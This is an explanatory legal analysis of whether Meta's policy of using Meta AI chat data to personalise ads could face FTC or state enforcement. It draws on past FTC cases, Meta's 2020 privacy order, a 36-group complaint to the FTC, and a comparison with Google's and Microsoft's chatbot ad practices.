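Section 5 gives the FTC two separate grounds for a case. The agency restated the first, deception, in the Federal Register (2016). A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect what they do or decide about a product. If a practice is aimed at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

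A practice is unfair if it meets all three parts of another test:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. The benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

A company can therefore act unfairly without misleading anyone. The FTC has relied on this test when a company changed its terms and then applied the new terms to data it already had.

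### Gateway Learning, 2004

The FTC described its case against Gateway Learning, the seller of Hooked on Phonics reading products, as its first over a material change to a privacy policy. Gateway had promised parents on its website that it would not sell, rent or loan their personal information without their explicit consent. It had also promised to tell them about material changes and let them opt out.

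According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Complaint* (2004), Gateway began renting out customers' information in April 2003 despite its promise. Marketers received parents' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with their children's gender and age range, and used them for direct mail and sales calls. On 20 June, Gateway posted a new policy that allowed it to share names, addresses and phone numbers unless customers objected. It did not alert customers to the change, and it kept renting out information collected under the old policy. It suspended the rentals around 1 July, having earned about $4,608.

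The FTC alleged deception because Gateway had broken its promises about renting data, about children and about notice of changes. It alleged unfairness because Gateway had applied the new policy to data it had already collected.

Gateway settled without admitting it had broken the law. The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Decision and Order* (2004) required it to pay the $4,608 to the Treasury. The company also had to get opt-in consent before sharing information collected before the June change, or applying any later material change to data it already held. This was stricter than Gateway's own policy, which had promised customers only an opt-out.

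The FTC used the same unfairness theory in 2011 against Facebook, which also settled. The FTC alleged that in December 2009 Facebook had made public some profile information that users had restricted under their earlier settings.

### 1Health, 2023

1Health.io, formerly called Vitagene, sold DNA tests and health reports. Until April 2020, its privacy policy let it share personal information only in limited circumstances, such as with a customer's doctor or the lab that analyzed the sample. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of 1Health.io Inc., Complaint*, the company's new policies that year allowed it to share this information with supermarket chains, supplement makers and others for their own marketing. The policies also applied to existing customers, but 1Health did not notify them directly or ask for their consent.

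1Health had reserved the right in its old policy to make changes and to treat any later use of the service as agreement to them, but the FTC brought the case anyway. This is relevant to Meta, which notifies users of changes and lets them decide whether to keep using its products. However, many people open Instagram every day, while someone who mailed 1Health a saliva sample in 2018 might never have visited its website again.

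1Health had not yet shared any data under the new terms, but the FTC argued that the company could do so at any time without further notice, and alleged that the change itself was unfair. WSGR Data Advisor's *FTC Announces Proposed Settlement with 1Health.io Genetic Testing Firm* (2023) objected that the complaint did not explain how the change had caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. This criticism is reasonable because, although the FTC named possible harms from unauthorized access to genetic information, such as discrimination, the new policy had not yet given anyone that access.

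WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Action Against 1Health.io* (2023) presented the case as part of a shift, because the FTC had historically treated retroactive changes as deceptive rather than unfair. But the FTC had already charged Gateway with unfairness. The bigger change was that the FTC objected to new terms before the company had applied them.

The other four charges concerned false claims about security and about the handling of data and DNA samples. The Federal Register's *Vitagene, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023) sets out the settlement, under which 1Health had to:

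- pay $75,000
- get a person's express consent before giving their health information to any third party
- tell its labs to destroy DNA samples they had kept for more than 180 days
- run an information security program, with outside assessments every two years for 20 years

When the FTC announced the settlement, Samuel Levine, then its director of consumer protection, said the law prohibits "unilaterally applying material privacy policy changes to previously collected data". FTC staff later said, less firmly, that such changes "may be" unfair or deceptive. *A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026* (2026) describes a looser rule, under which a company risks a violation if it makes retroactive changes without notice and a chance to opt out. Gateway and 1Health both settled, so no court decided in those cases whether an opt-out would be enough.

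### The FTC's position since the post

Andrew Ferguson replaced Lina Khan as FTC chair in January 2025, and the agency has since removed some guidance published under her. Bellan (2025), in *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source*, named three deleted posts about AI. According to Raw Story's *Trump admin raises 'serious concerns' with latest mass scrubbing of gov sites*, the FTC had already removed four years of business guidance posts in March 2025. The February 2024 post is not among the three Bellan named, and the FTC still listed it on its website on 1 May 2026. This does not necessarily mean the current leadership agrees with it.

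The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over retroactive changes to privacy terms since its staff published the warning. *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026) covers several of the agency's recent privacy and AI cases, none of which concerned changed terms. Christopher Mufarrige directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection but was giving his own views.

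Mufarrige's views would make such a case harder to bring. He argued that privacy, unlike price, is often a secondary consideration when people choose a product, so a company's claims about it "may be less likely to be material". He made an exception for products that companies promote for their privacy. If the FTC adopted this view, it would need better evidence that a vague notice about data had changed what people did.

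Mufarrige also defended the Commission's December 2025 decision to cancel an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews. He argued that the original complaint had not shown a likely injury and had ignored the benefits of AI. The same objection could apply to the 1Health case, where the FTC acted before the company had shared anything under its new terms.

The Commission's membership has changed as well. All three commissioners who voted for the 1Health settlement were Democrats. By April 2026, only two of the five seats were filled, and Republicans tend to use the FTC's unfairness authority more sparingly, according to Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026). Large technology companies may be an exception, since Ferguson has said that the era of deference to them is over, but it is unclear whether he meant privacy as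 well as competition.

In spring 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said his key question was what a reasonable user would expect. MLex's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* (2026) reported that he expected future cases to depend on details such as a misrepresentation or a material omission. That would allow a case over a misleading notice, but probably not one based only on the principle that companies should ask first.

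### Was Meta's change secret or retroactive?

Meta publicized its change much more than Gateway or 1Health did. It issued a press release and gave about ten weeks' notice, so a charge that it kept the change secret would probably fail.

The charge that the change was retroactive is also weak, because Meta has reportedly left out chats from before 16 December 2025. That exclusion has two possible gaps. First, the assistant's memory could carry details from older chats into new ones. Second, if people linked WhatsApp to Accounts Center before Meta announced the policy, Meta would be relying on that earlier choice to use their new chats. Someone who linked them in the summer of 2025 to make signing in easier could not have known that this would later allow her WhatsApp chats with Meta AI to influence her Instagram ads.

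Gateway and 1Health had each made a specific promise that their new terms contradicted. Meta does not appear to have promised users that it would keep AI chats out of ads. People could learn very little from its 2023 reference to unspecified "other purposes," but that wording makes it hard to call the later use of chats for ads a broken promise.

Naidu found that Meta's revised policy also dropped Facebook's stated limit on sharing identifying details, such as usernames, with third parties. This is the closest parallel to 1Health. If Meta applied the new wording to details collected while the limit was in force, the FTC could argue that the change was retroactive even if Meta had not yet shared anything. The FTC would still need to show that the change was likely to cause substantial injury, which was the weak point of the 1Health complaint.

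### The vague notice and the missing choice

The first notice users saw is a better basis for a deception case because its opening line did not mention AI, chats or ads. The line was not false, so the FTC would have to argue that Meta misled people by leaving out important information. Meta could answer that users could reach the details with one click. The FTC has long held that fine print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline, but Meta's opening line was vague rather than clearly wrong.

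Meta's stronger defense may be that people already assumed their chats influenced ads, as its privacy manager told reporters. If reasonable users expected this, the omission would not have misled them. The FTC could test the claim by showing the notice to a sample of users and asking what they thought was about to change. It could also ask Meta for its records of how people read its privacy policy.

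The heading "You're in Control" in Meta's announcement might also support a deception claim. Users could reasonably take it to mean they could stop Meta from using their chats, although most of the tools under it only adjust what Meta shows them. But the FTC would have to show that ordinary users saw the announcement and that the heading affected what they did.

Section 5 does not generally require a company to offer an opt-out before it uses new data for its own ads, so the lack of one is not a violation in itself. An opt-out matters more in an unfairness case, because it affects whether people could reasonably avoid any harm.

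Suppose the woman in Denver dismisses the notification in October and asks Meta AI in January for advice about her divorce, which is not an excluded topic. A few days later, her husband sees ads for divorce lawyers on her phone and learns that she plans to leave him. Meta could say that she was free not to use the assistant. The FTC could reply that she had no reason to avoid it, because the notice she saw did not mention chats. If the first line had told her plainly that Meta would use her chats for ads, she could have asked someone else. The vague notice and the lack of a choice therefore strengthen each other in an unfairness case.

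The FTC would still have difficulty proving substantial injury. Most people whose chats influence their ads will see something like an ad for boots, which is hardly an injury. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness allows it to count a small harm to many people, but the agency would first have to show that harm occurred, and an invented story about a divorce is not evidence of that.

The FTC would also have to weigh the benefits. Mufarrige described a February 2026 workshop where panelists said that behavioral ads pay for online content and disproportionately benefit small businesses. These benefits are real, but most would remain if Meta offered an opt-out. People who like relevant ads could keep them, while advertisers would lose some information about people who did not want to share it. Meta would also lose revenue, perhaps a lot if many people opted out.

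The FTC's current leadership might take more interest in teenagers, since Mufarrige put protecting children online at the top of the agency's privacy priorities. A 14-year-old is probably less likely than an adult to understand that "personalize your experiences" in the notice refers to ads based on chats. However, Meta's answers in Japan suggest that it uses only adults' chats for ads there. If it does the same in the United States, this argument would apply only to recommended posts.

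An FTC case against the policy would be possible but difficult on the known facts. It would be much stronger if internal documents showed that Meta had expected users to misunderstand the notice, or if the company had used older chats after all. Meta has also been under an FTC privacy order since 2020, and the FTC could act on a violation of that order without proving deception or unfairness.

### State limits on using conversations for ads

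States can go further than the FTC. TechFreedom points out that Section 5 does not itself override state law, and that state rules on unfair or deceptive practices remain valid unless they conflict with federal law.

General state privacy laws may not help with chats, however. Colorado gives the woman in Denver a right to opt out of targeted advertising, but its definition excludes ads based on what she does on a company's own websites and apps. She can opt out of ads based on her visits to unrelated shopping sites, but probably not Instagram ads based on a question she asked Meta AI in Instagram. Colorado does require companies to get consent before processing sensitive data, such as information about a health condition.

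Utah has a much stricter rule for one kind of chatbot. House Bill 452, which took effect on 7 May 2025, is now part of the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025). A company that supplies a mental health chatbot may not use what a person in Utah tells it to:

- decide whether to show them an ad, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself
- choose which product or service to advertise to them
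- customize how an ad looks or reads

The ban also appears to cover ads that the company shows in another app because of a conversation, since it is not limited to ads inside the chat. It applies to all topics, not just sensitive ones, so the company cannot show someone boot ads because they mentioned hiking boots to a mental health chatbot. Covering all topics avoids much of the difficulty of filtering conversations by topic. The law makes no exception for people who consent.

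Companies may still advertise a specific product in the conversation if they clearly label the ad and disclose any sponsorship or business relationship behind it. They may not sell what users type to third parties or share it with them, except for some health information, such as records that a doctor requests with the user's consent.

This applies to Meta AI only if it meets the law's definition of a mental health chatbot. The software must hold conversations similar to the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. The supplier must also present it as able to provide therapy or help with mental health conditions, or a reasonable person must believe that it can. Meta presents Meta AI as a general assistant, so it would probably argue that the law does not apply. Utah could respond that some people use it like a therapist and reasonably believe that it can help them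 manage their anxiety. It would be much easier to apply the law to a chatbot character that introduced itself as a counselor.

Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the rules and can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. If it counted each affected user as a separate violation, a company could be fined up to $25 million for 10,000 users.

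## The complaint to the FTC and what has followed

On 30 October 2025, four weeks after Meta announced its December 2025 policy, 36 organizations wrote to the FTC asking it to stop the policy before it took effect. EPIC and the Center for Digital Democracy, a group that campaigns against intrusive digital marketing, led the letter. The other signers included Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America.

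The letter relies on Section 5 and on the FTC order that has bound Meta since 2020. The order matters because a company that violates an FTC order can face civil penalties, which are generally not available for a first violation of Section 5.

### Where the 2020 order came from

The FTC first put Facebook under a privacy order in 2012. In July 2019, the US government accused the company in federal court of violating that order, partly by misrepresenting how much control users had over the privacy of their data. Facebook settled for $5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations.

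According to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), Judge Timothy Kelly of the federal district court in Washington, DC, entered the settlement on 23 April 2020. The FTC issued the new privacy order four days later, with two commissioners dissenting. The settlement consists of a court judgment with the FTC order attached, and Meta and the FTC are still arguing about who may change the order. The order will last until at least April 2040.

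The parts most relevant to chats are these:

| Part | What it does | Does it stop Meta from using chats for ads? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Bans misrepresenting how Meta uses data or how far people can control it | Only if Meta misled people |
| II | Requires consent before Meta shares certain nonpublic information with third parties beyond what a user's settings allow | No, if the data stays inside Meta |
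| IV | Bans using certain phone numbers for ads | No |
| VII | Requires a privacy review before each new or modified practice | No, but Meta must document its decision |
| VIII | Requires an outside assessment of the privacy program every two years | No |
| XV | Lets the FTC demand sworn reports and documents within 14 days | No, but it could reveal a violation |

### The privacy review

EPIC and its co-signatories argue that using chats for ads is "plainly" a new or modified practice, and that Part VII of the order therefore requires Meta to assess the risks. The text supports their argument. The order covers any information combined with a user ID, which would include a chat linked to someone's account, and it requires a fuller written report when Meta materially changes how it uses such information.

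That report must describe the data, the notice to users, the risks and the safeguards. It must also list any other known safeguards that would reduce the risks and give Meta's reason for not adopting each one. An opt-out is an obvious candidate. If Meta considered one, its files should include the reason it decided against it.

The order does not require Meta to offer an opt-out. The report must describe how users will consent, "if any" mechanism for consent exists. Meta decides whether to approve the practice. The report goes to an outside assessor and to Mark Zuckerberg, whom the order names. Zuckerberg must also certify every quarter that the privacy program complies with the order in all material respects. The FTC receives a copy of the quarterly report if it asks for one.

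The letter says that Meta's assessment must be subject to formal FTC review, but the order does not require this. Under the order, the FTC may read the assessment but does not have to, and Meta can go ahead without its approval. The letter does not claim that Meta skipped the assessment. It asks the FTC to find out whether Meta did, which would take little more than a written request.

### Whether the order requires consent

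Part II, the order's main consent clause, covers only sharing with third parties. Meta uses the Denver woman's question about boots within its own systems, so Part II does not require Meta to get her consent.

Part II might require consent for sharing chats with the "integrated partners" mentioned in Meta's revised privacy policy if the chats include information that a user's privacy settings restrict. However, the order defines this information as profile details and user-generated content, such as photos and status updates, and it is unclear whether a conversation with an assistant qualifies. Part II also exempts service providers that use the data only on Meta's instructions to provide something the user requested.

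The order does limit some uses inside Meta. The government had alleged that Facebook misrepresented how it would use phone numbers people gave it for a security feature. Part IV bans the company from using such numbers for ads if it collected them before the order took effect. Part VI requires Meta to get consent before creating facial recognition templates for many of its users.

Both sides can cite these clauses. Meta can point out that the FTC wrote explicit limits where it wanted them and wrote none for conversations. Its critics can reply that the phone number allegation concerned Facebook's use of its own data for its own purposes, so a practice can break the law even if no outsider sees the data. But Facebook had allegedly misled people about the phone numbers, and the critics would have to show that Meta did the same with chats.

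### Whether Meta misled users

Part I bans Meta from misrepresenting, "expressly or by implication", the extent to which it protects the privacy or security of people's information. The ban covers what Meta says about how it uses the information and how far people can control it.

EPIC complains that Meta did not disclose this use of chats until October 2025, but Part I does not state that an omission counts as misrepresentation. The FTC would probably need to identify a statement Meta made about chats that implied it would keep them out of ads. Meta could also cite its 2023 letter to Senator Markey, which raised the possibility of using chats for ads.

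The letter also criticizes Meta's email to users, but the line it quotes names both AI and ads: "We'll start using your interactions with AIs to personalize your experiences and ads." Gizmodo reported a vaguer line about using information "in new ways." If the same email contained both lines, anyone who read past the vague one could have learned what was changing. That weakens the deception case considerably, at least for people who opened the email. Some users may have seen only a notification inside an app.

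The heading "You're in Control" in Meta's announcement may be a better target under Part I, because the order specifically mentions users' control over their information. Part I also does not mention whether a statement affected anyone's decisions, which the FTC would normally have to consider in a deception case under Section 5. Meta could reply that it accurately described each tool under the heading and never promised an opt-out. A judge might accept that, since most readers would not take the heading alone as a promise that they could stop Meta from using their chats.

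### The claims under Section 5

The letter's deception claim under Section 5 is that people reasonably expect companies not to make money from private chats without clearly saying so. This contradicts the Meta privacy manager who said people already assumed that their chats influenced ads. Neither side offered a survey to support its view. The letter cites research showing that people tell chatbots sensitive things, but they may do so whether or not they expect ads based on what they say.

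To support its unfairness claim, the letter lists harms including loss of privacy, discrimination through profiling, psychological harm and a chilling effect on free expression. For example, someone might stop asking about a drinking problem after learning that the conversation could affect what Meta shows them. The letter also warns that personalized feeds could expose minors to harmful content or reinforce unhealthy behavior.

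The policy had not started, so the signatories could not point to anyone it had hurt. A later complaint could include people's actual experiences.

### The five requests

The signatories asked the FTC to:

1. say publicly whether it had reviewed Meta's risk assessments and whether Meta had misrepresented the new practice, and publish its findings
2. open a formal Section 5 investigation
3. make Meta suspend the policy until the FTC had finished investigating, published its findings and approved the practice
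4. resume and finalize changes to the 2020 order that it had proposed in 2023
5. issue guidance that treats conversations with AI as presumptively sensitive, requiring opt-in consent for adults and ruling out commercial use for minors

The FTC had the power to do the first two without first deciding that Meta had broken the law. It could have requested the risk assessment in November 2025 and read it before the policy started, though it might have had to withhold confidential business information from the public.

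The third is much harder to justify under the order, which has no procedure for suspending a practice while the FTC investigates. The FTC can ask a federal court for an injunction under separate powers, but it would need evidence of a likely violation. Guidance would be easier to issue but would not bind Meta.

### The responses from Meta and the FTC

Smalley reports in *Coalition calls on FTC to block Meta from using chatbot interactions* that Meta declined to comment on the letter. In a prepared statement, John Davisson, EPIC's director of litigation, said the FTC had "a sordid history of letting Meta off the hook" and described Meta AI as "a chatbot that pretends to be your friend".

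The policy took effect on schedule. Soon afterward, Gizmodo asked Meta and the FTC for comment, and neither responded immediately. Gizmodo said it was an open question whether the FTC would act and noted the Trump administration's support for AI. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential and could have requested Meta's risk assessment without announcing it, so its public silence is weak evidence about whether it has acted.

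The FTC already had another way to learn about the practice through an inquiry it opened in September 2025 into chatbots that act as companions. It required seven companies, including Meta, to answer questions about how they make money from users' engagement and how they use or share personal information from conversations. Meta's answers could be relevant to the letter, but the FTC sent the questions before Meta announced the policy. The inquiry was also mainly about children, and this kind of study does not accuse any company of breaking the law.

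### The proposal to protect minors' data

The changes in the fourth request date from May 2023. The FTC alleged that Facebook had let some app developers keep receiving users' nonpublic information after saying it would cut them off. It also alleged that coding errors in Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13, had let children talk to people their parents had not approved.

The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* would bar Meta from using data about people under 18 to target ads or develop its algorithms. Meta would also have to delete the data it had collected about someone as a minor unless that person agreed, within six months of turning 18, to let Meta keep it.

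The proposal would therefore prevent Meta from using a 15-year-old's chats to choose ads. If Meta already uses only adults' chats for ads, as its answers in Japan suggest, this would change little. The ban on developing algorithms with minors' data could matter more, because Meta has not given a similar assurance about training. The proposal might also limit the use of teenagers' chats to recommend posts, though Meta could argue that this is part of operating its service, which the proposal allows.

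The proposal would still allow ads based on adults' chats, but it would make the privacy review more demanding. Meta would have to explain why it needed each type of data and could not delete it sooner. It would also have to consider a wider range of harms, including emotional distress, damage to relationships and "thwarted expectations". A review of the December 2025 policy would then have to consider cases like that of the woman whose husband learns from an ad that she wants a divorce.

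Another clause in the proposal could have delayed the policy itself. If the assessor's latest report found material gaps in Meta's privacy program, the clause would bar Meta from introducing new or modified "products, services, or features" until it had fixed them. According to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*, the FTC said in 2023 that an evaluator had found several such gaps. But Meta could argue that the freeze does not cover choosing ads from existing chats, because that is a practice and not a feature. The proposal's privacy review covers any new "practice", but the freeze does not mention practices.

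The Commission voted 3–0 to issue the proposal. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that one of the three, Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, questioned whether the limits on minors' data were closely enough related to the earlier orders or violations. His objection would apply even more strongly to a new clause on adults' chats, because the alleged violations did not involve chatbots.

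### Who can change the order

In its formal reply to the proposal, Meta argued that the FTC could not modify the order without the company's consent and that the court had exclusive jurisdiction over the order. Meta also asked Judge Kelly to block the FTC's proceeding. In November 2023 he ruled that he had not kept jurisdiction over the order, even though it was attached to his judgment.

In January 2025, the FTC decided that it could modify orders that companies had agreed to, subject to the outcome of Meta's appeal. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) concurred in that decision but joined only part of the Commission's opinion. He became chair later that month, so the signatories were writing to a chair who had already supported the FTC's authority to modify such orders.

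Meta won its appeal that spring. MLex's *Meta’s US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025) reported on 16 May that the appeals court had found Kelly did have jurisdiction, because of a provision in the court judgment. The appeals court did not decide whether the FTC could change the order, but sent the case back to Kelly to consider Meta's arguments.

The FTC stayed its proceeding on 30 July 2025. Hughes (2025), in *FTC pauses administrative case against Meta as court decides agency's authority*, linked the pause to the court case. The letter, sent three months later, called the delay "indefensible". That seems too harsh, because the FTC risked spending months on a proceeding that a judge might then declare unlawful. In June, the FTC had also opposed a pause in Meta's separate lawsuit challenging the proceeding on constitutional grounds, according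 to Law360's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission et al*. The judge granted that pause anyway. Still, children have not benefited from the proposed limits during the delay.

Meta then renewed its request for an injunction against the FTC. In April 2026, the government asked the court to reject the request, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). The government argued that when Meta settled, the law already allowed the FTC to modify its own orders, subject to later review by an appeals court. Meta argues that the FTC cannot rewrite a federal court's final judgment. Both arguments are plausible because the FTC order and the court judgment were parts of one settlement.

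The two sides returned to court on 12 November 2026. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported that Meta's lawyer told the judge that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement. No ruling appears to have been reported since.

If Meta wins, the FTC will probably have to persuade the court to change the order before it can add limits on minors' data or any other new terms. If the FTC wins, it can resume the proceeding, but it must still decide whether to adopt the proposal. None of the three commissioners who voted for the proposal in 2023 was among the three who received the letter.

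Neither result would settle whether the December 2025 policy violates the existing order. The FTC can already demand documents about the policy, and if it found a violation, the government could go to court, as it did in 2019.

### New Mexico's $25 billion judgment

States can also sue Meta over what it says about privacy. On 21 October 2026, a court ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for violating the state's Unfair Practices Act, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). That is five times the amount of Meta's 2020 settlement with the FTC. A jury had found that Meta made willfully deceptive statements about data privacy, about misinformation and hate speech, and about its investigation of apps after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. Meta disputes the verdict.

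The case did not concern chatbot data, so the judgment does not directly address the December 2025 policy. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) mentions the $375 million verdict and $567 million award that New Mexico won over harm to children, which are separate from this judgment.

The verdict is still partly relevant because the statements the jury found deceptive included Meta's claims that people controlled how it shared their information and that it did not sell or provide personal information to advertisers. The finding should make Meta more careful with phrases like "You're in Control", especially if the judgment survives Meta's challenge. It does not show that advertisers receive conversations with Meta AI.

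Hunton points out that state attorneys general can bring such cases under ordinary consumer protection laws, even in states without a general privacy law. A state could therefore challenge Meta's statements about chats without waiting for the FTC or for a ruling on the 2020 order. It would need evidence that those particular statements were misleading. Meta would cite the email that named both AI and ads in its defense.

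Individual users cannot sue under Section 5, and they generally cannot enforce an FTC order if they were not a party to it. Many state consumer protection laws allow private lawsuits, but some require the person to have lost money or property. Someone who saw an unwelcome ad after confiding in Meta AI might find that hard to prove.

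## What other advertising companies say about chatbot data

Like Meta, Microsoft and Google use AI conversations to choose ads. Microsoft uses conversations with its chatbot, Copilot, and Google uses questions people ask the AI features in its search engine. In August 2026, Google said it was not using chats from Gemini, its separate chatbot app, for ads. Both companies let people turn ad personalization off, while Meta only lets them adjust which ads they see.

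Amazon, Snap, X and TikTok also sold ads before they introduced AI assistants. The table below does not include their terms, so it can't show how common Meta's approach is across the industry. TikTok told the Japanese government in 2026 that it does not use chats for ads, but that answer came from a review of its practices in Japan.

The table is based mainly on Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* and October 2026 privacy policy changes, and on Microsoft's *privacy controls*. "Not stated" means that the answer isn't in these documents, although it might be on another page.

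| Question | Gemini app | AI features in Google Search | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the terms | 10 August 2026, revised since | Privacy policy of 16 October 2026 and undated help pages | App version of 18 August 2026 |
| Do conversations personalize ads? | No, as of that date | Yes, depending on settings | Yes, depending on settings |
| Where do the ads appear? | Not applicable | Google services, including Search and YouTube | In Copilot; unclear for other services |
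| Is it on by default? | Not applicable | Saving history follows earlier choices; connecting Gmail or Photos is optional | Not stated |
| Can people turn it off? | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| Excluded topics | Not applicable | "Sensitive categories", such as religion and health | Not stated for ads |
| Excluded ages | Not applicable | Not stated | Under 18, for personalized ads |
| Excluded regions | Not applicable | Not stated, except for connected apps | Not stated |
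| How do users learn of changes? | Google promises to tell them | Not stated | Not stated |

### Google's different rules for Gemini and Search

Google wrote in its August notice, "Your Gemini Apps chats are not being used to show you ads." Under that notice, if the woman in Denver asked the Gemini app which boots to buy, Google would not use her question for ads.

If she puts the same question to AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, Google treats it as a search. Google can save her question and the AI's response in her Search Services History, which it uses to personalize ads if her settings allow it. She might then see an ad for boots on YouTube. As with Meta AI, the record can include a brand that the assistant recommended but she never typed.

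Gemini and AI Mode can answer the same question in much the same way, so many people probably don't realize that different rules apply. The rules depend on the product and have little to do with how private the conversation is. Someone asking for advice about a divorce would have more protection from ads in Gemini than in AI Mode, at least under the August terms.

Google also told the Japanese ministry that it does not use chats for ads, which is consistent with its notice for Gemini. For Search, the accuracy of that statement depends on whether AI Mode counts as a chatbot, so regulators have good reason to ask about each product by name.

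Google's assurance about Gemini covers the chats but not everything that results from them. When people use Gemini with another Google service, such as YouTube, that service may save the activity under its own policy. If the woman in Denver asks Gemini to find a video about winter hiking and watches it, YouTube may keep a record, and deleting the Gemini chat would not delete that record. Google could then show her a boot ad because of the video without breaking its assurance about the chat. People can choose in Google's ad settings whether their YouTube history affects the ads they see.

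### Old choices and new settings in Search

Three settings affect what happens to a question asked in AI Mode:

- Search Services History controls whether Google saves it to the person's account.
- Personalized Recommendations controls whether Google uses saved activity to tailor search results, feeds and AI answers.
- Personalized ads, in a separate tool called My Ad Center, controls whether activity on Google's sites and apps can affect ads, according to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*.

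If the woman in Denver turned off Personalized Recommendations, she would stop getting tailored answers but could still see ads based on her searches. She would need to use the third setting to keep her AI Mode conversations out of personalized ads. Turning off the first setting would also stop Google from adding new conversations to her history.

Google is gradually introducing the first two settings to replace Web & App Activity and Search Personalization. It carries over people's most recent choices, so anyone who had both old settings on will have both new ones on. This respects the choices of people who had opted out. But someone who last looked at Web & App Activity in 2020, years before AI Mode existed, may not know that the history now includes AI responses. The history can also include images and audio, depending on their settings.

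Unlike Meta's December 2025 policy, this arrangement gives people a real way to refuse. But they have to find the right setting, and if they leave the relevant settings on, most of what they say about themselves in AI Mode will be available for ads.

### How Gmail and Photos came to influence ads

In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its AI draw on a person's Gmail, Google Photos and other services to give more relevant answers. People have to choose to connect these services. In March, Google said that people who connected them to AI Mode saw no ads there and that this "isn't changing right now." It also said it expected to show them ads eventually, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*.

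About seven months later, Google began testing those ads. On 16 October, it updated its privacy policy to say that it doesn't use people's Gmail, Photos or Drive content to personalize ads unless they make it available to other Google services that support personalized ads. Osmundson (2026) explained the change to advertisers in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*.

In help text quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, Google says it will not base ads "directly" on a person's Gmail inbox or photo library. But it also says that Search may refer to "summaries, excerpts and inferences" from these sources to personalize its answers, and that Google may use the same information for ads. An excerpt is part of the email itself, so the word "directly" offers less protection than it might seem to.

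For example, the woman in Denver might connect her Gmail account and ask AI Mode what to pack for the weekend. If AI Mode finds an email confirming her booking at a mountain cabin, it could suggest snowshoes. Google could then use the booking to show her a shop's ad for snowshoes, without the shop seeing her email.

Google says it does not personalize ads based on sensitive categories such as race, religion, sexual orientation and health. Like Meta, it has to filter this information out, which may be harder for Google because an inbox contains appointment reminders, receipts and other people's news in addition to the kind of information its owner might choose to type into a chatbot.

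ETV Bharat's *How To Turn Off Personalised AI* (2026) reports that Personal Intelligence is in beta for eligible users over 19, and that Google does not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. Google has therefore kept this source of ad data out of most of the places where Meta held back its chat policy. The exception is South Korea, which Meta excluded but which is not on the reported list of places Google excludes.

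People can disconnect an app at any time, but this does not necessarily remove the data Google has already taken from it. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, points out that saved data may remain in Search Services History. People would have to delete it there too. ETV Bharat recommends turning off Personalized Recommendations to "switch off the tracking altogether", but that overstates the setting's effect, because a different setting controls whether Google saves history.

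Google's change resembles the problem with Meta's Accounts Center. People who connected Gmail in March did so while Google was telling the press that the feature had no ads. The help text that Search Engine Roundtable quoted doesn't mention whether people who had already connected their apps must agree again. Google had warned in a trade publication that ads were likely, so it did not break a promise, but such a warning reaches few users.

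It is also unclear how Google told people about the new policy. Android Authority published Sood's article on 23 October, and ETV Bharat credits the site with reporting the change first. If so, the first press report came a week after the change, which suggests Google did not publicize it widely, although it could have notified users directly without attracting coverage.

### How long the promise about Gemini might last

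In its August notice, Google follows its statement about ads in Gemini with another promise: "If this changes, we will clearly communicate it to you." This commits Google to giving notice, but not to asking for consent, offering an opt-out or excluding old chats from the change.

Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, though users can change this to three months, 36 months or indefinitely. If Google started using chats for ads, it could already have a year and a half of someone's conversations, including any imported from another company's chatbot. Meta reportedly committed to excluding older chats, but Google's notice contains no such commitment.

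If Google did use those older chats, the FTC might have a better case than it has against Meta. Google has told users in a privacy document that it keeps AI chats out of ads, and Meta appears never to have told its users this. People who relied on Google's statement could argue that it had applied looser terms to chats they had under stricter ones. Google would reply that it described only its current practice and warned that this might change.

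People who don't want to take the risk can use temporary chats or turn off a setting called Keep Activity. Google says it still keeps these chats with the person's account for 72 hours, and it can keep them for up to three years if the person submits feedback about them. Keep Activity also controls whether Google uses future chats to improve its AI. By August, Google was training models on many Gemini chats but not using the chats for ads.

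The August notice gives Google's legal bases in the EU and the UK for purposes such as answering questions, improving services and preventing fraud, but not for advertising. Under the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment against Meta, Google would probably need users' consent to use Gemini chats to personalize ads in the EU.

In December 2025, the trade publication Adweek reported that Google had told advertisers to expect ads in Gemini in 2026. Dan Taylor, a Google vice president responsible for ads, denied this, saying there were "no current plans" to introduce them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2025).

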